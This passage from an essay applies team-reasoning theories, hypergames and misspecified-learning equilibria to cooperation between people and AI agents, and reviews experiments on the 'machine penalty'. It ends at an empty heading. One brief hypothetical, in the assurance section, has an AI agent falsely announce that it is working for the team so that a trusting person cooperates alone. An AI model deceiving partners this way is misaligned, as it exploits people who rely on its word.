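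Even among people, having "some sense" of ω falls well short of the common knowledge that the calculation needs. Suppose I am a team reasoner and know that ω is 0.8, but I think only three in four team reasoners put it high enough to cooperate. The chance that a given member cooperates is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is below the two-thirds threshold for cooperating, so I should defect. If all of them in fact know that ω is 0.8, my mistake about their beliefs has stopped me from cooperating even though I was right about ω.

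Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, asks what could justify a team reasoner's belief that the others are team reasoners too. He argues that this belief must be rational without resting on evidence if team reasoning is to be truly different from individual reasoning. That is hard to accept for a mixed group. A person who wants to know whether an AI agent acts for the group would surely look at what it has done or how it was built, and it is not obvious why she should trust a belief formed without such evidence.

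Bacharach's theory also uses a single ω for everyone. To let the members differ, let *h* be the probability that the person acts for the group and *a* the probability that the AI does. With *u* = −1, joint cooperation is best when 1/*h* + 1/*a* is at most 3. Even if the AI is certain to act for the group, the person must do so at least half the time for joint cooperation to be best.

Suppose that *h* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.9. If the person and the AI both knew this, they should cooperate, for an expected gain of 0.12. Instead, each assumes the other is like itself. The person puts both probabilities at 0.6 and expects cooperation to lose 0.12, so she defects even when she is thinking of the group. The AI puts both at 0.9, expects cooperation to gain 0.63, and cooperates nine times in ten. The pair averages −0.9, far worse than any pair with these payoffs could do by sharing one mistaken ω.

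Telling the AI the true value of *h* would not help. Joint cooperation is still best with 0.6 and 0.9 in the formula, so the AI would keep cooperating alone. To stop, it would have to know that the person underrates it. Telling the person the true value of *a* does help, because she then cooperates when she thinks of the group, and the AI was already cooperating.

Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, dropped the assumption that team reasoners know ω and made them learn it. They placed 100 simulated agents on a grid, where each played Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Some agents were circumspect team reasoners, each with its own value of ω. The rest followed standard theory, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and choosing partly at random in the other two games. The team reasoners tried out different values of ω and kept those that had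 earned them high payoffs over roughly the last dozen rounds, so they could settle on a false value.

The payoffs gave members rather poor evidence about their neighbours. In Hi-Lo, a partner who chooses High may be a team reasoner or may have picked it by chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, only team reasoners cooperate, but a defector may be either a selfish agent or a team reasoner with a low ω. Distrust can therefore seem self-confirming, as it did in the stag hunt.

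The team reasoners did best against the standard agents where Hi-Lo and stag hunts were common, and worst where prisoner's dilemmas were. More team reasoners raised everyone's payoffs, except when the agents played only Hi-Lo. But their advantage disappeared once Noichl and Marx let the selfish agents learn about their neighbours too. The simulation included no people, and its agents were much simpler than language models, so it provides little evidence of how accurately people or language models would estimate ω. It does show that agents can benefit from team reasoning while each relies on its own rough estimate.

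### Wavering between "I" and "we"

Bacharach never explained where ω comes from, and in 1999 he called this "an important lacuna" in his theory. He suggested, among other things, that people are more likely to think as a group when their interests are in harmony. Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo later measured harmony by the correlation between the players' payoffs. Smerilli shows that this measure can be the same whether or not individual and group interests conflict. They conflict in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. They don't conflict if the same four pairs of payoffs are rearranged so that both players' selfish choices lead to 3 each. Harmony is −0.8 in both games.

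Smerilli's own account starts from a worry that Bacharach noticed but could not fit into his theory. A player who is about to cooperate may realise that the other player could be counting on this and planning to defect. To think this, she must see the game both as "ours" and as "mine", but in Bacharach's theory anyone who sees it as "ours" is already committed to acting for the group. Bacharach did think that people could flip between the two views, as they do with the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, and Smerilli models this flipping.

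Thinking as "I" and thinking as "we" each lead to a solution, and each creates a temptation to leave the other's solution. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who has settled on mutual cooperation could gain 2 by defecting alone. For a player who has settled on mutual defection, the temptation is that the pair's average would rise by 2 if both switched. In Smerilli's simplest version, the chance of flipping from "we" to "I" is proportional to the players' combined individual temptations, *f*, and the chance of flipping back is proportional to the group's temptation, *T*. In the long run, the player thinks as "we" for a share *T*/(*T* + *f*) of the time.

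In a three-option game that Smerilli works through, each player could gain 10 by abandoning the group's best outcome, and the pair could raise its average payoff by 9 by leaving the selfish outcome. She adds the two players' temptations to get 20, so the chance of acting for the group is 9/(9 + 20), or about 31 per cent. Hi-Lo has no such conflict, because a match on High satisfies both individual and group reasoning, and a player who reaches it stops wavering.

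The answers depend heavily on how one combines the temptations. For the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, adding them gives a one in three chance of acting for the group, and averaging them gives one in two. Smerilli gives one in two for the prisoner's dilemma in the harmony comparison, which fits an average but not the sum she used for the three-option game. One in two is also close to the cooperation rates in experiments, but this is weak support because the formula leaves so much freedom. An experiment in Smerilli's thesis, *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning* (2014), varied the payoffs in coordination games to see which features favour team reasoning. The results were mixed. Team reasoning failed to predict people's choices when it pointed to an outcome that was worse for both players than another and no more equal.

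If people do waver, a member's ω is not a fixed trait. An AI agent that has watched someone cooperate in games with little temptation would overestimate her ω in a game with more. The agent would also be wrong to classify her permanently as selfish or loyal on the basis of one choice. We can't infer from the model whether AI agents waver too, because it is about which way of seeing a problem comes to a person's mind.

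### Planning around an unreliable member

Bacharach described *restricted team reasoning* for cases where the members know exactly who will not act for the group. The remaining members do the best they can for the group, given what the others will do. Smerilli's thesis quotes a similar principle from Donald Regan's 1980 moral theory, that each agent ought to cooperate with "whoever else is co-operating" to bring about the best consequences possible, given how the non-cooperators behave.

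Suppose two people share a workshop with a robot that always takes the left-hand aisle. They can treat its route as a fact about the room and agree to use the right-hand aisle. This works even if the robot isn't on the team and has no beliefs about them.

Bacharach preferred the circumspect version because, as Gold explains, people are often unsure who will act for the group and what the others will do instead. The restricted version also does harm when the group wrongly assumes that a member will not act for it. In the three-member example, if two people decide that their AI partner will never do its share, they will not do theirs either, and they get 0 when they could have had 1 with a reliable partner. If the task needed only two of the three, they would lose much less by planning to do it without the AI. Restricted team reasoning is better suited to a member that is a simple script, whose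 behaviour everyone can inspect, than to an AI agent that adapts to what people do.

### Acting only on assurance

In Gold's account of Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning, which has no ω, a member acts for the group only if she has reason to believe that each of the others identifies with the group, accepts its goal, and both endorses and acts on mutually assured team reasoning. She has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she accepts as true, by rules of inference she accepts as valid. The assurance can come from public commitments or from repeated experience of how people in a population behave. According to *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), members can endorse the principle independently of one another, and there can be assurance even when nobody is obliged to act on the principle.

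Sugden also restricts the group's goal. He wants the theory to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, so he rules out goals such as the highest total payoff, which could leave some members worse off. His team reasoners will not knowingly risk being exploited.

People who act for the team only when they have assurance that others will too can still be exploited if that assurance is mistaken. If an AI agent falsely announces that it is working for the team, a person who accepts the announcement as assurance will cooperate alone. Requiring stronger evidence makes this less likely, but it also means that people will have assurance less often.

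Mixed groups raise another difficulty when an AI agent always acts for the group, whatever anyone else does. Such an agent does not meet Sugden's second condition, read strictly, because it cooperates unconditionally and so does not endorse *mutually assured* team reasoning. A person who followed the theory exactly would therefore refuse to cooperate with the most reliable partner she could have. The condition makes more sense as a guard against partners who might back out, and one could probably relax it for an agent that will not.

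Coordination can also fail when members follow different versions of team reasoning. Suppose that an AI agent reasons circumspectly, correctly believes that the person cares about the group's goal, and cooperates. The person is waiting for assurance that the agent has not thought to give, so the agent cooperates alone. Both correctly believe that the other is willing to act for the group, but they misjudge what the other needs before doing so.

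### Overconfidence and distrust compared

The table applies both versions to the prisoner's dilemma with *u* = −1. Both members of each pair follow the same version and hold the same belief about ω, and neither has any assurance beyond that belief.

| True ω | Believed ω | Circumspect pair gets | Mutually assured pair gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

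Sugden's version gives better advice when members overestimate how likely the other is to act for the group, as long as they do not mistake a high estimate for assurance. Believing that the other will probably do so isn't enough to make them cooperate, so they lose nothing when their estimate is too high.

A defender of Bacharach could reply that the estimate was wrong, not the rule, and that refusing every gamble forgoes substantial gains. A pair that acts on estimates of 0.8 gains 0.32 when ω is 0.8 and loses 0.25 when ω is 0.5. If those are the only two possibilities, the pair gains on average as long as the estimates are right more than about 44 per cent of the time.

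Bacharach's version works better under mild distrust. In the last row of the table, both members would always act for the group, but each thinks the other has a one in ten chance of not doing so. The circumspect pair cooperates anyway and gets the full benefit, while the mutually assured pair gets nothing. When distrust is severe enough to push the believed ω below the threshold, as in the middle row, both versions lead to defection. But if the group would rather have one cooperator than none, circumspect team reasoners cooperate however little they trust each other.

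Supporters of Sugden's view would answer that members who distrust each other should seek assurance before they act, and that the stalled pair in the last row could have gained it by exchanging commitments. This is a good reply where members can make believable commitments. It does not help two drivers, or a driver and a driverless car, when they have a second to decide which goes first.

He would also object to scoring the two versions by the group's expected payoff, since maximising that payoff is Bacharach's aim, not his. The objection has some merit, because the group's payoff does not show who bears the loss. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two members who defect out of distrust share the loss, each getting 1 instead of 3. When a trusting member cooperates and the other defects, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. A person who overestimates an AI partner therefore bears the whole loss,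 while whoever the partner works for gains.

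## Members who misread each other's payoffs or the group's goal

Two members who are certain to act for the group can still fail if they disagree about the group's goal. Gold notes that existing theories treat this goal as common knowledge among team reasoners, though she thinks theorists could relax the assumption.

Suppose a person and an AI agent each write half of a report, in either a detailed style (A) or a brief one (B). The report is useless unless the styles match. The person thinks the group would prefer a detailed report, but the AI has inferred from its instructions that the group would prefer a brief one.

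| Combination | Group payoff, according to the person | Group payoff, according to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both write A | 3 | 2 |
| Both write B | 2 | 3 |
| One writes A, one writes B | 0 | 0 |

Each member chooses the combination it thinks is best for the group and does its own part in it. The person writes A, the AI writes B, and the group gets 0, the worst result on either view. Both acted for the group, so ω was 1, and a circumspect team reasoner who knew this would have expected the group to get 3 and seen no reason for caution. Sugden's version of team reasoning should prevent this failure, because it requires each member to have reason to believe that the others accept the group's goal. In practice, the person may be reassured when the AI says "I'm working for the team", even though she still doesn't know which goal the AI thinks the team has.

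The person's goal error may also lead to a reasoning error. She expected anyone acting for the group to write A, so after the mismatch she may conclude that the AI was acting for itself and trust it less next time.

Now treat the numbers as the members' own payoffs, and suppose that they reason by best reply and predict each other accurately. They have two ways to match. If the person knows that the AI will write B, she writes B too and gets 2 instead of 0. If the AI knows that she will write A, it writes A. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and best-reply reasoning does not choose between them. (In a third equilibrium, each member randomises and picks its favourite style with probability 0.6. They then match only 48 per cent of the time and expect 1.2 each, which is less than either would get from a sure match on the other's favourite.)

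A team reasoner who discovers the disagreement can likewise give way by taking the other's choice as fixed. This works if only one of them does it. If each learns the other's view of the goal but thinks the other still doesn't know its own, the person switches to B, the AI switches to A, and they mismatch again.

Some disagreements about the goal are harmless. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together gives two members the highest total payoff and also gives the worse-off member more than any other outcome would. So a member who cares about the total and one who cares about the worse-off member will both hunt stag without needing to find out that they disagree.

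### What may count as the group's goal

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) describes a game in which the choice of goal matters. Two people want to go to a concert together. The first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, but the first gets more out of either concert than the second does.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
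| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the group's goal is the highest total, both should choose Bach, which gives 7 against 5. If the goal is to give the worse-off member as much as possible, both should choose Stravinsky, which gives that member 2 instead of 1. So two members who know every payoff in this table and care about the group can still end up at different concerts if they have different goals in mind. An AI agent whose designers told it to maximise total benefit could easily have this problem with a user who cares more about fairness.

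Another of Istrate's goals is to minimise the largest share of efficient outcomes that any member would have preferred. (An outcome is efficient if no other would be better for one member and no worse for the rest.) Here that means tossing a fair coin, which gives the two people 4.5 and 1.5 on average. They must both act on the same toss, because with separate tosses they would be apart half the time. Separate tosses are much worse in larger groups. If ten members each toss a coin to choose between two equally good options, they will all match only once in 512 attempts on average.

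Theorists of team reasoning disagree about the goal too. According to Gold, Bacharach used the average payoff in an early example and later suggested that groups probably respect fairness and prefer any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none. He offered these as hypotheses to test, not as part of the definition of a group goal. Sugden's requirement that everyone gain does not settle which concert to attend, because going to either one together is better for each person than going alone. Karpus and Radzvilas, in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, propose a measure of how mutually advantageous an outcome is, which could help rank such options.

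Adding up payoffs also requires comparing them between people, as Gold points out, whereas each member's ranking of the outcomes is enough to tell whether one outcome is better for everyone. Suppose someone measures the second concertgoer's enjoyment on a different scale and multiplies all her payoffs by four. Neither person's preferences have changed, but Stravinsky now has the higher total (11 against 10) and Bach is now better for whoever is worse off (4 against 3), so each rule now selects the other concert. When both members are people, one can at least argue about which scale is fair. It is much less clear how to compare a person's enjoyment with the reward that a designer has assigned to an AI agent.

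Experiments have not shown which goal people adopt. Colman, Pulford and Rose ran two experiments, one with lifelike stories and one with abstract games, and found that most people preferred the team-reasoning choices. Gold reports that the outcomes counted as team reasoning because they were better for both players than an equilibrium, but that they also gave the highest total payoff. People could have been pursuing either goal, so the results support team reasoning but don't show an AI's designers which goal to give it.

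### Can any outcome be the group's goal?

Istrate objects that team reasoning is too permissive, because for any efficient outcome, some group payoff makes it the best. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the group's payoff could be the column player's payoff plus a tenth of the row player's. This rises whenever either player gains, so it meets the usual minimum requirement. The best outcome, at 5, is then for the row player to cooperate while the column player defects. Mutual cooperation scores 3.3, mutual defection 1.1, and defection by the row player alone 0.5. Other weights could justify mutual cooperation or defection by the row player alone. Mutual defection is the only outcome that no such payoff can justify, because it is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

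Some groups do have lopsided goals, and Istrate mentions parents who make sacrifices for a child. The objection is more serious if one infers the goal from what the group did, since the theory can then explain any efficient outcome afterwards but cannot predict one. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes a definition that seems to encourage this inference, describing a team's preference as a ranking "revealed in the team's decisions". Such a ranking doesn't help the two report writers, because they have to know the group's goal before they choose, and their choices later reveal only that they disagreed.

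The reply to this objection is to fix the group's goal on independent grounds before looking at what people do. Sugden's restriction rules out the lopsided payoff above, because the row player would get 0 when she could have had at least 1 by defecting. Bacharach's hypotheses also restrict the goal, which makes them testable, though they allow a wider range of goals. Standard game theory needs a similar restriction, because one can also justify almost any choice by inventing suitable preferences for the person who made it. The objection matters in practice for mixed groups, because the instruction "act for the group" doesn't specify a goal, and two AI agents that both follow it faithfully may pursue different ones.

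### Hypergames

Members can also be wrong about each other's individual payoffs. In 1977 Bennett introduced the *hypergame*, in which each member plays the game it thinks it is in. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of members and the game each one perceives. A perceived game consists of a member's beliefs about who is involved, what each of them can do, and how each of them ranks the outcomes, and any of these beliefs can be wrong.

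Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of two rock-paper-scissors players, one of whom doesn't realise that scissors is an option and so would think that paper cannot lose. Hypergame theorists call the result a strategic surprise, and Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the case with a well-known analysis of the fall of France. A person who doesn't know that her AI assistant can cancel bookings as well as make them could be surprised in the same way.

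In a stag hunt, for example, the members misread each other's payoffs if each thinks the other would get only 2 when both hunt stag, but the other would actually get 4. Each cell gives the person's payoff, then the AI's.

| Person, AI | Actual game | Person's perceived game | AI's perceived game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Stag, rabbit | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Rabbit, stag | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
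| Rabbit, rabbit | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Each member is wrong about only one payoff. The person believes the AI does better hunting rabbit whatever she does (3 rather than 2 if she hunts stag, 3 rather than 0 if she doesn't), so she expects it to hunt rabbit and does the same. The AI reasons the same way about her. Each therefore perceives a game with only the worse of the actual game's two equilibria.

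This is a first-level hypergame, in which nobody suspects that the others see a different game. At the second level, at least one member knows that perceptions may differ. At the third, members also have beliefs about how the others perceive each other's games. Moving up a level does not always help. If the person learns the AI's real payoffs, but also learns that the AI thinks she would get only 2 from a joint hunt, she still expects it to hunt rabbit.

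A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that is a Nash equilibrium in every member's perceived game. Here only joint rabbit hunting qualifies. In the report example, both members writing A would qualify, as would both writing B. A mismatch would not qualify, although two team reasoners with different goals would produce one. The concept identifies combinations that members would be content to keep, which are not always the ones their reasoning first leads them to choose.

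Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that used hypergames in ways suited to software agents, in areas such as cybersecurity and robotics. They list misaligned perceptions between people and AI agents among the applications researchers have yet to explore.

### Errors that play never exposes

The report writers would know at once that something had gone wrong, since each expected 3 and got 0. The rabbit hunters would not notice a problem, because each correctly expected the other to hunt rabbit.

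*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which players can hold some wrong beliefs about each other. Each player's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs about how the others play. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about those situations too.

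In a stag hunt with simultaneous choices, both hunting rabbits is a Nash equilibrium even without a false belief. The false belief does more damage if the person goes first and the AI can see where she is heading before it chooses. Suppose the AI would follow her to the stag, but she still thinks it prefers rabbit. She heads for the rabbits, the AI sees this and does the same, and they get 3 each, day after day, when they could have had 4 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because heading for the stag would be her best reply to what the AI would actually do. But it is self-confirming, because her one false belief is about how the AI would respond to a choice she never makes. Having only ever seen her hunt rabbits, the AI may also wrongly think she likes them best.

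She would not misjudge the AI's response if she knew its payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines the equilibrium concept by letting players use what they know about each other's payoffs. If the person knew that the AI gets 4 from a joint stag hunt and 3 from a rabbit, she could work out that it would follow her if she hunted stag.

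She could also just try it. Suppose that she thinks there is a probability *x* that the AI would follow her, that it would respond in the same way every time, and that they have *N* days of hunting left. If it follows her, she gains 1 on each of those days. If it doesn't, she loses 3 on the first day and goes back to rabbits. Trying is worthwhile if

*x* > 3/(*N* + 3)

The threshold is the familiar 0.75 with one day left, about 0.23 with ten days, and about 0.03 with a hundred. An error like hers is therefore most likely to last when members are nearly certain of it, don't expect to meet again often, or don't think ahead. It is also harder to correct when the two choose simultaneously, because the AI would be hunting rabbit on the day of her trial, and she would go hungry and feel she had been right.

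### Settling on the least wrong model

Some errors persist even when members try every option. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies players with misspecified models, meaning roughly that the possibilities they consider do not include the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate the idea with a coin. A person watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As she updates by Bayes' rule, she becomes more and more certain that the chance is 0.6. She can never reach 0.5, because she gave it no weight to begin with. If she had considered only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally well, she would swing indefinitely between near certainty that the coin favours tails and near certainty that it favours heads.

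The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly a model fits. It is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the true probabilities predict the data better than the model does, so it is 0 for a model that matches the true probabilities. For the fair coin, it is about 0.02 for the model with 0.6 and 0.09 for the next best, the model with 0.3.

In a game, what a member sees also depends on what she does. Let *Q*(*y* | *a*) be the true probability that she sees outcome *y* after taking action *a*, given how the others play. Let *Q*θ(*y* | *a*) be the probability according to one of the models she considers, θ, and let σ(*a*) be how often she takes action *a*. Leaving aside any private information she may have, the divergence for model θ is

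*K*(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(*a*) Σᵧ *Q*(*y* | *a*) ln[*Q*(*y* | *a*) / *Q*θ(*y* | *a*)]

A combination of strategies is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if each member has a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action she takes is optimal given that belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to models for which *K* is as small as it can be among those she considers.

Nash equilibrium keeps the first condition but replaces the second with a requirement that beliefs be correct. Because σ(*a*) is 0 for an action she never takes, the second condition limits her beliefs about such actions only through her choice of models. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the truth is among the models she considers but her own choices never reveal it.

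To apply this to the stag hunt, suppose again that the person goes first, but that the AI is now less consistent. It hunts stag with probability 0.9 on days when she heads for the stag and 0.1 on days when she heads for the rabbits. She does not consider that the AI may be responding to her, so her models all have it hunting stag with some fixed probability θ.

If she always hunts rabbit, she sees the AI hunt stag one day in ten. Her best model is then θ = 0.1, which fits everything she has seen. On that model, hunting stag is worth only 0.4, so she keeps hunting rabbit, and the pair are in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If she had always hunted stag, she would have settled on θ = 0.9, valued stag at 3.6 and been right to continue. The same pair can reach either outcome, depending on how they start.

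Now suppose she hunts stag one day in ten, against her own judgment. (Esponda and Pouzo allow for such departures by adding random shocks to the payoffs.) The AI joins her on nine out of ten of these trials, and her average catch is 3.6, better than a rabbit. But she can only fit a single θ to all the days, and the best fit is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The divergence there is about 0.15, compared with 0.37 at θ = 0.5 and 0.86 at θ = 0.75. She therefore values stag at 0.72, attributes the successful trials to luck and goes back to rabbits. She would have to hunt stag on more than 81 per cent of days before her estimate of θ passed 0.75. If the AI went first and the person followed, an AI designed to keep one fixed estimate of each user's caution would make the same mistake.

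The first hunter was wrong about the AI but open to the truth, so the trials would have corrected that mistake. This hunter stays wrong after the trials because she considers only models in which her own choice makes no difference.

In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, but the instructor does not allow for this. She tends to criticise poor performances, which are usually followed by better ones, and to praise good ones, which are usually followed by worse ones. She concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm, and becomes too critical. She uses both methods all the time, so lack of experience doesn't explain her mistake. Someone who scolds an AI agent after its worst answers could also wrongly conclude that scolding helps.

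A member's error about herself can also lead her to misjudge something else. Esponda and Pouzo describe a person who overrates her own ability and never questions it. Her results depend on her ability plus her effort, multiplied by a rate of return that she has to learn. When her results are worse than she expected, she concludes that the rate of return is low. Suppose that her ability is 1 but she thinks it is 2, that the true rate of return is 1, and that her payoff is her result minus half the square of her effort. The best effort would be 1, but she settles on about 0.62 and comes to believe that the rate of return is also about 0.62. Her average result is then about 1.62, which matches her prediction, so she has no reason to reconsider. In a mixed group, a person who overrates her share of the joint work could in the same way come to underrate what she gains from working with an AI.

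Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. In one of their examples, a monopolist who misjudges demand can charge either 2 or 10. Whichever price he keeps charging, the sales he sees make the other look better. In the only equilibrium, he charges the lower price 35 times out of 36.

The theory also assumes that members never suspect all their models are wrong. The assumption is reasonable for someone unaware of her bias, and for an AI agent whose designers have fixed what it can represent. It is less plausible for a hunter who keeps a diary and notices that the AI is nearly always at the stag when she is. Esponda and Pouzo leave open which mistaken models survive once people can compare them with other models, and how someone should act if she knows her model is only an approximation.

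## What people get wrong about AI members

The hunter who kept going back to rabbits expected too little of her AI partner. People often cooperate less, or give less, when they believe that a partner is a machine. This drop, which researchers call the *machine penalty*, may not always reflect the same mistake, because it has at least two possible causes. People may expect a machine to behave badly and protect themselves, which is a behaviour error if the machine would have cooperated. Or they may take advantage of a machine that they correctly expect to cooperate.

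### Distrust or exploitation

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by recording what people did and what they expected their partner to do. Across nine experiments, 1,975 people in the United States each played one online game, once, with one partner. The experimenters told them truthfully whether the partner was another participant or an AI. In most of the experiments, they also said that the AI's developers were making it sensitive to outcomes in much the way people are. The AI actually cooperated at random, as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

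The clearest result came from a trust game in which the first player can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first. When a person had passed them the decision, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split, but only 34 per cent did when an AI had passed it. They had expected the AI to be at least as trusting as a person. Before they learned their partner's choice, 83 per cent predicted that an AI would pass them the decision, and 79 per cent predicted that a person would.

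The other games included Chicken, which resembles two drivers meeting where the road narrows. If both give way, each gets 70. If only one pushes on, that driver gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both push on, neither gets anything. The table gives the results of the first four experiments.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
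|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, moving first | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, moving second | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is large enough to rule out chance. People's expectations of the AI were fairly accurate. Because the AI copied people, the figures for cooperation with a person also show how often the AI cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, 52 per cent expected it to cooperate and it did so 49 per cent of the time. This check is rough, because participants had to predict one choice and could not give a probability. The largest mistake was in the trust game, where 55 per cent of first players expected the AI to return their trust and it did so 75 per cent of the time, but they were just as wrong about people.

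In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, even participants who expected their partner to cooperate were less likely to cooperate with the AI than with a person. The rates were 54 per cent with the AI and 71 per cent with a person in the prisoner's dilemma, and 57 and 73 per cent in Chicken. These results are much weaker than the trust game result. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a drop in cooperation as evidence, and the overall drops in these two games would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

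Karpus and colleagues included the stag hunt to check whether people simply like to beat machines. A player who expects her partner to hunt stag can earn more than her partner by hunting rabbit, but she earns less than she would by joining the hunt. Few people did this. Overall, 86 per cent hunted stag with a human partner and 80 per cent with an AI, a difference that could be chance. The gap was slightly larger among those who expected their partner to hunt stag (98 per cent against 91), which the researchers attribute to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI. So distrust may have played a small part.

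People in the ninth experiment were not asked to predict what their partner would do, so their expectations have to be inferred from their choices. The 326 participants played a game in which two players could pass a decision back and forth. The first player had reason to pass it on only if she expected the second to be kind to her, and he could be kind only by putting himself at risk for no extra gain. If he was, she chose either two dollars for herself and nothing for him, or one dollar each. People were about as willing to make the first pass to an AI (91 per cent) as to a person (86 per cent). At the last step, 43 per cent returned a person's kindness, but only 22 per cent returned the AI's. Those who took both dollars also felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

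### Why correcting beliefs would not be enough

An earlier test for telling error from conflict was whether true beliefs would change anyone's choice. In the trust game, second players already knew the AI had cooperated, so they had no false prediction to correct.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 36 per cent of the time with the AI and 49 per cent of the time with other people. Lower expectations of the AI account for an estimated one-fifth or so of that gap. Among those who expected the AI to cooperate, 54 per cent cooperated, compared with 16 per cent of those who expected it to defect. If people had been as optimistic about the AI as they were about other people, cooperation with it would have risen to about 38 per cent. This estimate assumes that those who changed their prediction would have behaved like those who had been optimistic all along.

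In Chicken, more trust can make things worse. With the payoffs above, a self-interested player does better to push on if she thinks the other will give way with a probability above 0.4. A driver who learns that driverless cars always give way therefore has an incentive to push in front of them. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising the benevolence of AI systems could invite people to exploit it.

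In team-reasoning terms, the problem is the person's own ω, the probability that she thinks of the decision as the group's. Learning that the AI is certain to act for the group would persuade a circumspect team reasoner to cooperate, but it does not turn a self-interested player into a team reasoner. There is some evidence that people think differently about human and AI partners. When participants explained their choices in their own words, those who had cooperated with a person mentioned mutual interest more often, while those who had cooperated with an AI more often mentioned their own interest.

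Karpus and colleagues suggest one reason people may not return a machine's cooperation. People may cooperate with each other because each sees the other as giving something up for a shared gain. If they think a machine just follows its programming, they don't see its cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return. Evidence about how the machine decides might change such a belief. But the experiments did not measure the belief, and it would have been true of the AI they used, which cooperated at fixed rates.

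If exploitation is the main cause, changing the payoff from exploitation should help. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* reports an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but only allowing both removed the bias against those partners.

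### The United States and Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and used an AI that copied the Japanese participants' cooperation rates. Second players in the trust game returned a person's trust 66 per cent of the time and an AI's 56 per cent, compared with 75 and 34 per cent in the American data. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with people (41 per cent) and the AI (42 per cent).

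The Japanese participants treated the AI better than the US participants did. Only 70 per cent of second players in Japan predicted that the AI would trust them, compared with 83 per cent in the United States, so higher expectations cannot explain the difference.

Karpus and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI agents more than they exploit humans. They pooled the trust game's second players with the prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation. In this group, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with the AI. That gap could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate real difference. They have better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game, and the American data were two years older and predated the pandemic.

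The groups differed most in how they felt afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Guilt might keep people from exploiting a machine even when they know they could get away with it. However, only people who had exploited the AI gave these ratings, and they did so after seeing the result, so the ratings don't show that guilt restrained the others.

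*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports that people in both Japan and the United States cooperated less with a partner they thought was a machine, though this depended on the partner's face. In the experiment, 945 people played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some were told that their partner was another participant, and others that it was a machine. The partner was always a script that defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. It had an animated face, typical of either the participant's own country or the other one. With a face from the other country, people cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds if they thought the partner was human and in 34 per cent if they thought it was a machine. With a face from their own country, the label made no clear difference.

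de Melo and Terada argue that people treat machines as outsiders by default, and that a familiar face can offset this. They inferred it from how people chose. The earlier American experiments count against the explanation, at least in its usual form, because people generally cooperate less with outsiders when they expect less from them, and those participants did not expect less from the AI. But the two kinds of experiment may be picking up different things. Over 20 rounds with a partner that begins by defecting, suspicion has more chance to matter than in a single game.

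### Who receives the machine's earnings

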